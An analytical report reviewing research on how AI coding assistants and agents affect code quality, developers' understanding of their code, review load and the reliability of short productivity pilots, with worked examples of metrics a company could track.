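An average rise of 39% can include projects that barely changed and projects that got much worse. One possible difference between them is whether a team tells its agents how to work. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Markdown is a simple text format), Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for configuration files that teams had committed to their repositories. A typical rule in these files might ban unexplained numbers in the code or require an agent to run a static analysis program before it finishes.

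The team first developed a scale on 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Level 1 has no AI configuration. Level 2 has rules, coding standards or settings. Level 3 adds reusable commands or agents with defined roles, and level 4 has workflows that coordinate several agents. Two thirds of the company repositories were at level 1 and none were at level 4. Of the AI configuration files, 74% had not changed since the first commit.

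The researchers then applied the scale to the 509 projects still available from the study of agents and repeated the analysis for each group. They focused on projects that had not previously used an AI editor, because hardly any of the others were at level 1.

| Change after agents arrived | No configuration files | Some configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
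| Duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The projects with files wrote at least as much code and gained about half as much complexity. The study can't establish that the files, which are short and easy to write, caused the difference. Among the projects with files and no earlier AI editor, only 3.8% had committed the first file before the month they adopted agents. In the rest, the files came that month or later, so they can hardly explain earlier changes in the code. Projects with files also had more stars and more pull requests, and may have had stricter reviewers or better models.

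The gap could also be due to chance. The two estimates for complexity are about 1.3 standard errors apart if treated as independent, and a gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five if configuration made no difference. For warnings, the gap is under one standard error. The researchers rightly call their results hypothesis-generating. Writing the files is still sensible because they take little effort and any harm is likely to be small, but complexity rose by 27% even in the projects that had them.

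### How long do AI-introduced problems stay?

Project-wide totals can't show whether anyone fixes the problems that AI tools introduce, so researchers have to track individual problems. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects with at least 100 stars. Each commit carried an explicit sign of one of five AI tools, such as an agent's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.

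The researchers ran static analysis on the files each commit changed, just before and just after the commit. They counted a warning as an introduced issue if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, of which about 89% were code smells, 6% were likely errors and 5% were security weaknesses. Only 9% of the commits introduced any issues, and those commits introduced 17 or 18 each on average.

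They then looked for each issue in the latest version of the project, matching it by the rule it broke and the surrounding code. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

Some problems lasted much longer than others. In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In Firecrawl, which extracts data from websites, the agent Devin passed a variable that did not exist, which would have crashed the program whenever that part of it ran. The maintainers fixed it after 42 days. In another project, Devin wrote a web request in December 2024 with no time limit, so it could wait forever if the other server failed to answer. The flaw was still there when the researchers checked.

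One would expect older issues to be rarer, since people have had more time to remove them. The data show no such decline:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Nearly four fifths of the issues from the latest three months were already gone. Developers seem to either remove a problem early, often while still working on the same feature, or leave it alone. If so, the first weeks are the best time to clean up, and a quality check at the end of the year would mostly find problems that developers no longer notice.

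The 22.7% survival rate is a rough estimate. The study counted an issue as resolved if developers deleted or completely rewrote its file, even if nobody meant to fix the issue. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that 14% were false alarms and that the program had judged survival wrongly in 15% of cases. Their reported error rates imply that the program had marked 45 of those 99 issues as surviving, twice the share in the full data, so the sample was evidently not typical. One possible reason is that a few commits introduced huge numbers of issues and were later undone, which lowered the overall rate. If so, an ordinary issue is more likely to survive than 22.7% suggests.

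The study's main limitation is that it has no figures for human-written code. Developers left code smells in their projects for years before AI tools existed, so these data don't show whether 22.7% is high or low. The researchers decided against a comparison because any group of "human" commits would contain undetected AI work.

The study compared the issues that AI commits introduced with those they fixed. The commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. They introduced more probable errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security weaknesses. The counting rule favours the tools, because an introduced issue had to be on a changed line, while any issue that disappeared counted as a fix, even if the commit had merely deleted the code around it. Code smells may therefore not have improved, and the balance for errors and security may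 be worse than reported.

### Two years of typing and deleting

Repositories record only what developers commit, so they miss much of the rewriting that happens earlier, in the editor. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 152 million events from the JetBrains editors of 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used JetBrains's AI assistant every month from April 2024 on, and half had never used it. Several of the researchers work for JetBrains, which sells the assistant and other programming tools.

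The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. Monthly deletions, which include backspaces and undone edits, grew by 102 each month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users. AI users therefore added about 17 deletions for every 100 additional characters typed, and non-users about 10. Developers who used AI apparently wrote more and deleted a larger share of it.

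AI users started a debugger as often as before, while other developers did so slightly less often. The researchers used debugger starts as a sign of code quality, but this is a poor measure, because a developer who uses the debugger less may have fewer bugs or may be asking a chatbot to find them.

In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, half believed that they edited their code as often as before. This suggests that a company can't learn about rework by asking its developers. The survey covered different people, though, so it doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits.

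The researchers' selection rules weaken the comparison. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months. Non-users only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024, and any month without activity counted as zero. A non-user who changed jobs or took a long break could therefore stay in the sample and pull the trend down, while an AI user who did the same in mid-2024 dropped out. Some of the difference in growth probably comes from these selection rules. They affect the ratio of deletions to typing less, because a break lowers both. Some "non-users" may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT, which the researchers could not see in the logs.

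### Why did long-lived projects not get worse?

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre et al., 2026) covers the longest period of the studies here. It compares the 2021, 2024 and 2026 versions of 50 mature open-source projects in Java and Python, all of which showed traces of coding agents by 2026. Each project dated from before 2021 and had at least 1,000 commits, and the median project had 62,000 lines of code and 110 authors. To account for growth, the researchers divided most of the counts from SonarQube, a static analysis tool, by the number of functions.

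Code smells per function were 7.3% lower in 2026 than in 2021, and SonarQube's estimate of the work needed to fix them was 11% lower. Complexity, likely bugs and security weaknesses showed no significant change. The fall in smells may be larger than 7.3%, because the statistical model uses the logarithm of one plus the number of smells per function, and the percentage appears to apply to that sum. For a project with 0.4 smells per function, taking 7.3% off 1.4 would lower the number of smells to about 0.3, a drop of a quarter. The median number of smells per function also fell by more than 7.3%, from 0.45 to 0.38 for Java and from 0.30 to 0.20 for Python.

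To see whether AI makes code more repetitive, the study also compared the functions that projects added in each period. New Java functions resembled each other less than older ones did, and Python showed no clear change. These results don't support the idea that AI has made all code more alike, though copying may have increased in particular projects.

These results and the Cursor study's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The Cursor study measured a project's total complexity. An agent that adds many functions of ordinary complexity raises that total without changing the average per function. The projects also differ in size, and one with 110 authors usually has reviewers and automated checks that one with three contributors lacks.

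Old code can also hide a change in quality. The median project grew by about 6% to 8% a year, so code added over two years makes up only about 13% of the total. If that new code had 30% more complexity per function than the rest, the average for the whole project would rise by about 4%, which is easy to miss among 50 projects. A company with a large, old codebase has the same problem, and would see an effect much sooner if it measured new and changed code separately.

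The study can't show that AI improved anything, because every project had adopted agents by 2026 and there was no comparison group. Five years is also long enough for many other changes, including better habits and clean-up campaigns unrelated to AI. The study is still useful evidence against the prediction that quality must collapse once projects adopt agents.

### Do the findings apply to companies and to current tools?

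Apart from the JetBrains logs, all of the evidence on outcomes comes from public projects. He et al. expect results at companies to be better in some ways and worse in others. An open-source volunteer can drop a frustrating tool, while an employee may have to keep using it, so both the speed gain and the extra code could last longer. Companies are also more likely to require reviews and tests, which could stop bad code before it is merged. Reviews only help if people do them, though, and they became less common at the company that doubled its pull requests. The share of reverted changes there stayed steady, but that doesn't show the code stayed readable, because developers don't usually revert code just for being hard to read.

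Another objection is that warnings are not defects. Most of them concern code smells, and a project can work despite thousands of unused variables. Cognitive complexity scores are meant to reflect how hard code is for people to read, so they may matter less where agents do most of the editing. The Cursor study partly answers this. Projects with more warnings and complexity later produced less code, so the scores measured something that affected the work. But none of the repository studies traced bugs back to AI-written changes. If hidden defects are accumulating, Alenezi expects them to show up in DORA's deployment rework rate. A company that records both complexity and rework rate could check whether services with rising complexity later need more repairs.

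The tools have also changed since these studies. Cursor's agent became its standard mode only in February 2025, after many of the projects in the study had adopted Cursor. The main results were the same for earlier and later adopters, but both groups used models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The JetBrains logs end in October 2024, before agents were common, and the study of agents ends in November 2025.

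Data on AI-authored commits up to March 2026 show no sign yet that stronger models are improving code quality. Such models may well write simpler code, and they could clean up old code that no company would have paid a person to fix. But commits from the latest three months introduced about 1.6 issues each, compared with 1.2 for those more than nine months old. Newer commits may simply be larger, so this doesn't prove that the code got worse, but a clear improvement should have reduced the number of issues per commit.

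Code written with an AI tool stays in a project after the team replaces the tool. A project that adopted Cursor in late 2024 still contains the code from its busy first two months with the tool, unless a person or a newer agent has since rewritten it.

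## Can people still understand and change the code?

Code written by an AI tool eventually has to be changed. Suppose an agent wrote the online shop's delivery-charge code last year. The developer in charge read the agent's summary, saw the tests pass and merged the change, which reached customers within 48 hours and never failed. All of its delivery metrics look good. Now the shop wants to deliver to Norway, and nobody on the team knows why the code rounds some prices twice. An experienced developer needs a week to find out before feeling safe changing it, and most of that week won't show up in the change lead time.

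Outages can reveal the same gap. In LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026), an engineering leader recalls incidents in which a rollback restored service within minutes, but nobody on the call could explain why it worked. A dashboard would show these as excellent recovery times. The cause was a new version of a service that wasn't supposed to affect anyone yet, and its team had insisted that it couldn't be responsible.

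The writer argues that AI makes such cases more common, because teams now merge code that nobody fully understands while their delivery figures improve. One junior engineer copied AI output into tickets instead of asking senior colleagues for help. The engineer looked busy until a critical project exposed how little they understood. Until then, reviewers had been correcting the AI's work through the engineer.

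The writer accepts that DORA never designed its metrics to measure understanding, and advises companies to keep the metrics but stop treating them as a complete account of a system's health. For critical systems, the writer also advises managers to write down what the metrics don't cover, such as changes a supplier makes to its login service, and to discuss at least one recent incident in detail.

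The article offers anecdotes and no data, and the writer concedes that companies had metrics that looked good and systems they couldn't manage long before AI. But researchers have tested two versions of the worry: that AI-assisted code may be harder to change for developers who didn't write it, and that the people responsible for the code may know less about it, even if it is well written.

### Can a newcomer change the code?

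Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested the first possibility with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to the recipe search in a small Java web application. They produced 39 solutions with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without.

In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 other developers one of these solutions. These developers had to extend the search again, this time to take account of cost, without using AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

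| Result for the second developer | AI-assisted code | Unaided code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Code quality afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Own rating of productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI assistance had no effect. All four p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the trial found no evidence that AI-assisted code is harder or easier to change.

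It could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. The 95% confidence interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes would be a slowdown of more than a fifth. The researchers had planned for 128 newcomers but had only 75, so they could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The times were also noisy. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers mostly replaced the recorded times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour.

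Random assignment made the two groups of newcomers comparable, but not the two groups who wrote the original code. In the first phase, the researchers gave the AI assistants to people who already liked using them, and this group contained more Java beginners. The AI users' other habits could have hidden an effect of AI, good or bad, on how easy their code was to change. These differences could also have affected the first phase's main result, a median time 31% shorter with AI.

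Borg and colleagues state several further limits. They collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common, and no participant gave an agent the whole task. The application had only about 2,500 lines, and each solution was handed over just once. The newcomers couldn't use AI, although most developers taking over code now would. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score in the table, and three other authors work for a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development.

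The researchers worry more about the volume of AI-assisted code than about its readability. One participant added 10,788 lines for a task where the median AI user added 123. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the code scored well, but someone would still have to navigate it.

A company can borrow the trial's main measure, the **time a newcomer needs to complete a standard change**. Twice a year, it could ask developers who have never worked on a service to add the same small feature to the current version, and record how long they take to pass a fixed set of tests. It should also report how many give up, because an average over the finishers leaves out the worst cases. In *Echoes of AI*, newcomers' times ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours, so comparing two small groups is nearly useless. The company would do better to have each person make one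 change in a service with a lot of AI-written code and another in a service with little, and see whether the gap between the two times widens from year to year.

Many companies already have an easier measure, the time it takes a new developer to merge ten pull requests. Reock reports that among DX's customers this time fell from 39 days to 33 between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and that it has more than halved since early 2024. He calls faster onboarding one of the clearest benefits of AI. That may be true, but an agent can write all ten pull requests, so the figure measures how soon newcomers produce accepted code, not how soon they understand the system.

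### How well do developers know code that AI wrote for them?

The newcomers in *Echoes of AI* had no knowledge of the code, so the trial could not show what the code's original developers had learned. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) examined this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one number, and asked the participant to find them without help.

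| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants knew their AI-assisted code less well than their handwritten code, but much better than a stranger's. They said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Five participants thought that making mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for errors.

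The loss was small compared with the time saved. Writing with AI took about 14.5 minutes on average, compared with 24.7 without it, while finding errors took half a minute longer. But each program was a single method, the test came in the same session, and the gap between hand-written and AI-assisted code was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. The gap was also larger for people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task.

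The other experiments mostly point the same way:

- Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a browser game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half a chatbot that gave only generic snippets. Agent users built a more accurate game but scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.
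- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding task and students without it 0.69. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 85% of the others.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a learning task with or without AI. The AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster.
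- Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that Copilot helped students to work faster and more correctly on existing code but did not improve their understanding of it.

Shen and Tamkin measured skill, meaning what people can do on new problems, while the first two studies measured knowledge of one program. A company might accept that developers forget individual lines, as they always have, but still worry if they become worse at programming.

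Balepur and colleagues also asked their students to extend the game without the agent. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from a better game. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse, so the agent had left them less able to build on the game.

Comprehension also varied with how people used the tools. Agent users who accepted edits one file at a time scored 0.78 on comprehension, while those who accepted edits by sending the next prompt scored 0.62, though the first group also knew more to begin with. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, students with better comprehension went back to look at their newly written code 4.7 times as often as the others.

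All of these experiments are small and short, and most of the participants were students. Oertel and colleagues used a modest model that ran on their own computers, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is now old. They also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could help or hurt understanding, since a developer whose first prompt produces working code has less reason to read it.

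The planted-error test works well as a comprehension check at a company. A colleague copies a change that a developer merged a few weeks earlier, plants four errors in the copy and times the developer's search for them. The developer then does the same with unfamiliar code of similar size. A developer who does no better on their own change approved it without learning the code. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment at first so that nobody would study the code unusually closely. A company can't hide the purpose for long, but it can choose the changes at random. It should also keep the results out of performance reviews, or people will avoid difficult code.

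Asking developers how well they know their code takes less effort but is less exact. In the experiment, a rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But 18 of 33 participants gave their handwritten and AI-assisted programs the same rating.

### From writing code to supervising it

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how a developer's job changes. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, sent professional engineers who used AI assistants the same core questions in October 2024 and April 2025. Of the 158 eligible people in the first wave, 95 also completed the second, so the researchers could compare each person's answers six months apart.

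In the second wave, 82% of respondents thought they spent less time writing code with an assistant than without one. Reviewing was the only one of six activities on which they leaned slightly towards spending more time. No single activity changed significantly between the waves. But when the researchers grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation and the other three as verification, the balance moved significantly towards verification, with the gap between the two groups growing from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

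Vella and Blincoe suspect that the usual categories miss much of the new work. They propose a category called supervisory engineering work, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Rewriting prompts and rejecting suggestions is not the same as reviewing a colleague's pull request, and an engineer probably wouldn't call it testing either. A time survey with only the old categories could therefore show hours saved on writing code without showing where those hours went. The researchers based the category on free-text answers, which one of them, a working engineer, classified alone. They offer it as an idea for others to test.

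In both waves, 84% of the engineers said AI had made them more productive, but the share who thought it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. The share who named maintainability as their main concern about the tools rose from 3% to 19%. Maintainability was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly.

The survey included only people who were still using the tools, so the 84% is probably too high because it leaves out anyone who gave up in frustration. Most respondents also changed their combination of tools between the waves. METR's trial showed that engineers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up, so these opinions are poor evidence about hours. They are much better evidence about confidence and worry, which affect what people do. A developer who is afraid of a component will put off changing it, whatever its complexity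 score.

In DX's surveys, developers' rating of how easy their code is to understand and modify rose by 3.8% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their confidence that a change wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1%. According to Reock, the two ratings normally move together.

One plausible explanation is that an assistant can explain any file on request, which makes code easier to read, but predicting the effects of a change requires knowledge of the rest of the system. Pull requests also nearly doubled in size over the period, and larger changes are harder to be sure of. The rise in perceived maintainability does not prove that the code itself improved, and without a comparison group both shifts could have other causes. Still, a company that asked only about maintainability would have seen no sign of a problem.

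### Who checks the extra code?

Much of the extra checking falls on the people who know the system best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Copilot had more code, commits and pull requests overall. But the core contributors, who maintain the projects, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more. Vella and Blincoe note that less experienced contributors accounted for most of the overall gain.

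An automated reviewer may not reduce maintainers' workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects before and after they adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. At first, maintainers received many more pull requests and had more to review. Later, people contributed less, but the increase in bots' pull requests persisted. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, while bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Faster reviewing apparently encouraged people and bots to submit more.

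Reviews also teach people about the system, but that benefit seems to be shrinking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 62% of surveyed developers agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One reason is that some of the conversation goes through the code author's agent. Developers were divided on whether reviews still help them keep up with the codebase, so the survey doesn't show a general decline in that benefit.

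A team average can miss this burden completely, so the useful measure is the **review load per senior engineer**. Suppose a team of six merges 120 pull requests a month, each with one human review, and its two senior engineers do 90 of those reviews. After adopting agents, the team merges 200 a month and lets an automated reviewer approve 80. People still review 120, an average of 20 each, and human reviews per merged change fall from 1 to 0.6. But the changes left for people are the difficult ones, so the senior engineers now do 110 of the reviews. Each senior engineer's load rises from 45 to 55 reviews, or 22%, even before accounting for larger pull requests.

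The count should include repeat reviews of the same change, since a reviewer who sends back a poor pull request three times has done most of the work of fixing it. Recording how much code senior engineers still write themselves also helps. If that amount falls while their reviewing rises, as in the open-source projects, they may gradually lose the first-hand knowledge that makes their reviews useful.

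### How many people could repair it?

For critical systems, the LeadDev article proposes asking how many people can explain the system from end to end, in plain language, in under five minutes. It describes an answer of two or fewer as a succession crisis. That threshold is a rule of thumb, but the question is good, and managers can ask it without any tools.

Companies have often estimated how many people understand a component by counting those who recently changed it in version control. Coding agents make that estimate unreliable. If seven developers each merged an agent's changes to a shop's payment code, the count would be seven, though perhaps only two of them could find a fault in it.

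A repair drill gives a better count of the **people who can repair a component**. The team plants a realistic fault in a test copy and gives it to randomly chosen members, one at a time. It counts only those who remove the fault and explain its cause within an hour, because anybody can restore an older version. Real incidents give similar evidence if the team records both when the service recovered and when it understood the cause. If the service recovers in 10 minutes but the team then spends three days searching for the cause, that suggests the problem the LeadDev writer describes.

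Research on other automated systems gives a reason to practice taking over when a tool fails. Vella and Blincoe cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people took over more slowly after an automated decision aid failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from working on a problem to watching it.

A team needs somebody who knows the code when its agent gets stuck. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants had been in loops in which the AI kept producing fixes that didn't work. But an agent could often find the fault faster than anyone on the team, especially as agents have improved, so a drill that bans AI tests a situation that may seldom arise. A company can therefore run the drill both ways, with some people using their usual agents and others working by hand. If people with agents repair nearly everything and can explain what went wrong, forgetting the details does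 the company little harm. If they restore the service but can't say why it failed, the company depends on the agent's explanation and should at least know which components this applies to.

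## How do short pilots mislead about longer effects?

Tangled code and lost understanding take months to slow a team down, but many companies decide whether to keep an AI tool after a pilot, a trial with a limited group that lasts from a few days to a few months. The best-known studies of these tools are similarly small and short, and their results range from tasks finished in less than half the usual time to tasks that took a fifth longer.

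### Four studies with four answers

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released its Copilot assistant to everyone. They randomly gave about half the programmers Copilot and asked everybody to write a toy web server that passed 12 ready-made tests. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Participants earned between $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The researchers did not examine the quality of the code. Three of the four worked for GitHub or Microsoft.

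*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

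These experiments lasted two to eight months, but the useful comparisons were shorter. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023, five months into the experiment, raised the share to 42.5%. In April the company ended the experiment early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. Cui and colleagues give the most weight to periods when the two groups' use differed most, such as March 2023. At the electronics manufacturer, some teams got the tool only six weeks before others. The 26% therefore mostly reflects developers' first weeks or months with an autocomplete tool.

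In the summer of 2024, Google tested its internal AI tools on 96 of its engineers. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) designed a task that resembled daily work at the company, with ten existing files and 474 lines of code that the participants had never seen. The task took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it. After adjusting for seniority and hours spent coding, the researchers estimated a time saving of 21%, with an interval from 40% faster to 3% slower. The researchers work for Google, whose tools they tested, and they warn that the true effect is a "moving target" because the tools keep changing.

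The METR trial that DORA cites got the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

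| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI | The measurement ended when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One new program | 56% less time | The code passed 12 tests |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | The developer completed the pull request |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | The engineer last used the code editor |
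| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks in familiar code | 19% more time | The developer had made the reviewer's changes |

These results can all be right, because the trials tested different tools on different work. A freelancer who starts from an almost empty file risks little by accepting a suggestion. A maintainer with five years' experience of a million-line project often knows the answer already, and the AI has no access to the project's unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues found that developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better, and they expect AI could still speed up work on small, new projects. None of the four trials followed the code after it was finished, so they can't show how much work it took to maintain.

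### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began repeating its study with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

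METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before turned the study down because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and three that take ten hours each by hand but four with AI. AI cuts the total from 58 hours to 40, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

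METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the remaining ones make working by hand look quicker than it is. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long a task had taken. Anyone who counted the waiting time as work made the agent look slower.

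METR thinks that AI probably sped these developers up by more than its figures show, but says that the data are only very weak evidence of how much. That reading is fair, because the estimates went from a slowdown to a possible speedup within a year, and most of the known errors make any speedup look smaller.

METR's repeat trial had 57 participants, but the developers with the most to gain from AI were missing. *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, from The Next Web, incorrectly reports that METR could not repeat the trial because developers refused. It also says METR published a survey instead in May 2026. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from the blog VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimate that AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. These estimates are of value rather than time, and nobody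 checked them against measurements.

### Why a pilot can look too good

Pilots often run while a tool is new. Participants get training and attention and know that managers are waiting for a result, so some try harder than they will a year later. Gains can also fade because the easy uses run out or the code becomes harder to work with. In the Cursor study, the gain in commits disappeared after two months. With that pattern, a three-month pilot would show an average gain of 23%, and a twelve-month study would show 6%.

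Pilots that rely on volunteers can also mislead, because people who offer to test a tool usually expect to like it. A company that then buys licences for everybody will get less from the rest. In the experiments that Cui and colleagues analysed, between 30% and 40% of developers never tried Copilot, although it was free and worked inside the editor they already used. If 65% of a company's developers use a tool and each completes 26% more work, the company's output rises by about 17%.

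Even that sum is valid only if early adopters are typical of later users. They may be those with the most to gain, such as recent hires, who were more likely to adopt Copilot at Microsoft and apparently gained more from it. Or they may be less active developers with time to answer an invitation. Cui and colleagues compared the randomised estimates with simpler ones covering everyone who adopted the tool. The simpler estimate was lower at Microsoft and higher at Accenture, so the error can be in either direction.

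Companies also tend to start with work that suits the tool. Becker and colleagues criticise the Copilot experiment's web server task because it is unlike most professional work and resembles a lot of the code the models were trained on. The choice of project can matter as much as the choice of task. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI raised output almost four times as much in newer code repositories as in older ones, so a pilot in a newer repository would have greatly overstated the gains in older ones.

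A short pilot can overstate the time an AI coding tool saves because it often ends before repairs are needed. Suppose a department merges 300 AI-assisted changes a month. Each saves an hour, but one in ten needs six hours of repair four months after the merge. A three-month pilot would show a saving of 300 hours a month. From the fifth month, repairs take 180 hours a month, which reduces the saving to 120. The average saving over the first year is 180 hours a month, so the tool still saves time, but much less than the pilot showed. If each repair took 12 hours, repairs from the fifth month would take 360 hours a month, more than the tool saves.

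Cui and colleagues found one early sign of such problems. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran automatic builds far more often, but the share that succeeded fell by about 17%. At Microsoft, the success rate did not clearly change and reviewers approved a slightly larger share of pull requests. Neither company's figures cover what happened to the code afterwards.

Participants in a small pilot also benefit from using their colleagues' review time, an advantage that disappears when everyone gets the tool. In the earlier example, eight developers open eight pull requests a day, and one reviewer can handle ten. If two of the developers join a pilot and each opens 50% more, the reviewer receives nine a day and the average delay rises from half a day to a day. All eight developers wait longer, so comparing those in the pilot with the other six doesn't reveal the added delay. When all eight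 use the tool, the reviewer receives 12 a day and never catches up.

Finally, failed pilots tend to go unreported. Accenture started another Copilot experiment but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% drop in pull requests, but it is too uncertain to mean much on its own. Cui and colleagues report this result in an appendix, and including it lowers their combined gain from 26% to 21%. A company that reads only published success stories can't correct for results like this.

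### Why a pilot can look too bad

Developers have to spend time learning a tool before it saves them any. A developer who spends 20 hours learning an agent and then saves two hours a week is still eight hours behind after six weeks, so a team that ran a six-week pilot would reject the tool. The developer breaks even after ten weeks and is 84 hours ahead by the end of the year.

Poor pilot results are often blamed on developers still learning the tool, but the trials offer little support for this. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others. At Google, engineers who often used AI tools did not gain significantly more from them than their colleagues did. Cui and colleagues found hints that Copilot's benefit grew with use, but their randomised data were too sparse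 to confirm it. Agents may take longer to master than autocomplete, because people have to learn what to delegate and how to check the result. Even so, anyone who attributes a poor result to learning should be able to estimate when the learning will end.

A team's testing and release systems also limit what a pilot can find. The online shop would see no benefit from a faster agent while it deployed only on Thursdays, and the weaker team in Alenezi's simulation became faster once agents also helped with testing and deployment. Ending a pilot before such changes makes the old system's limits look like limits of the tool.

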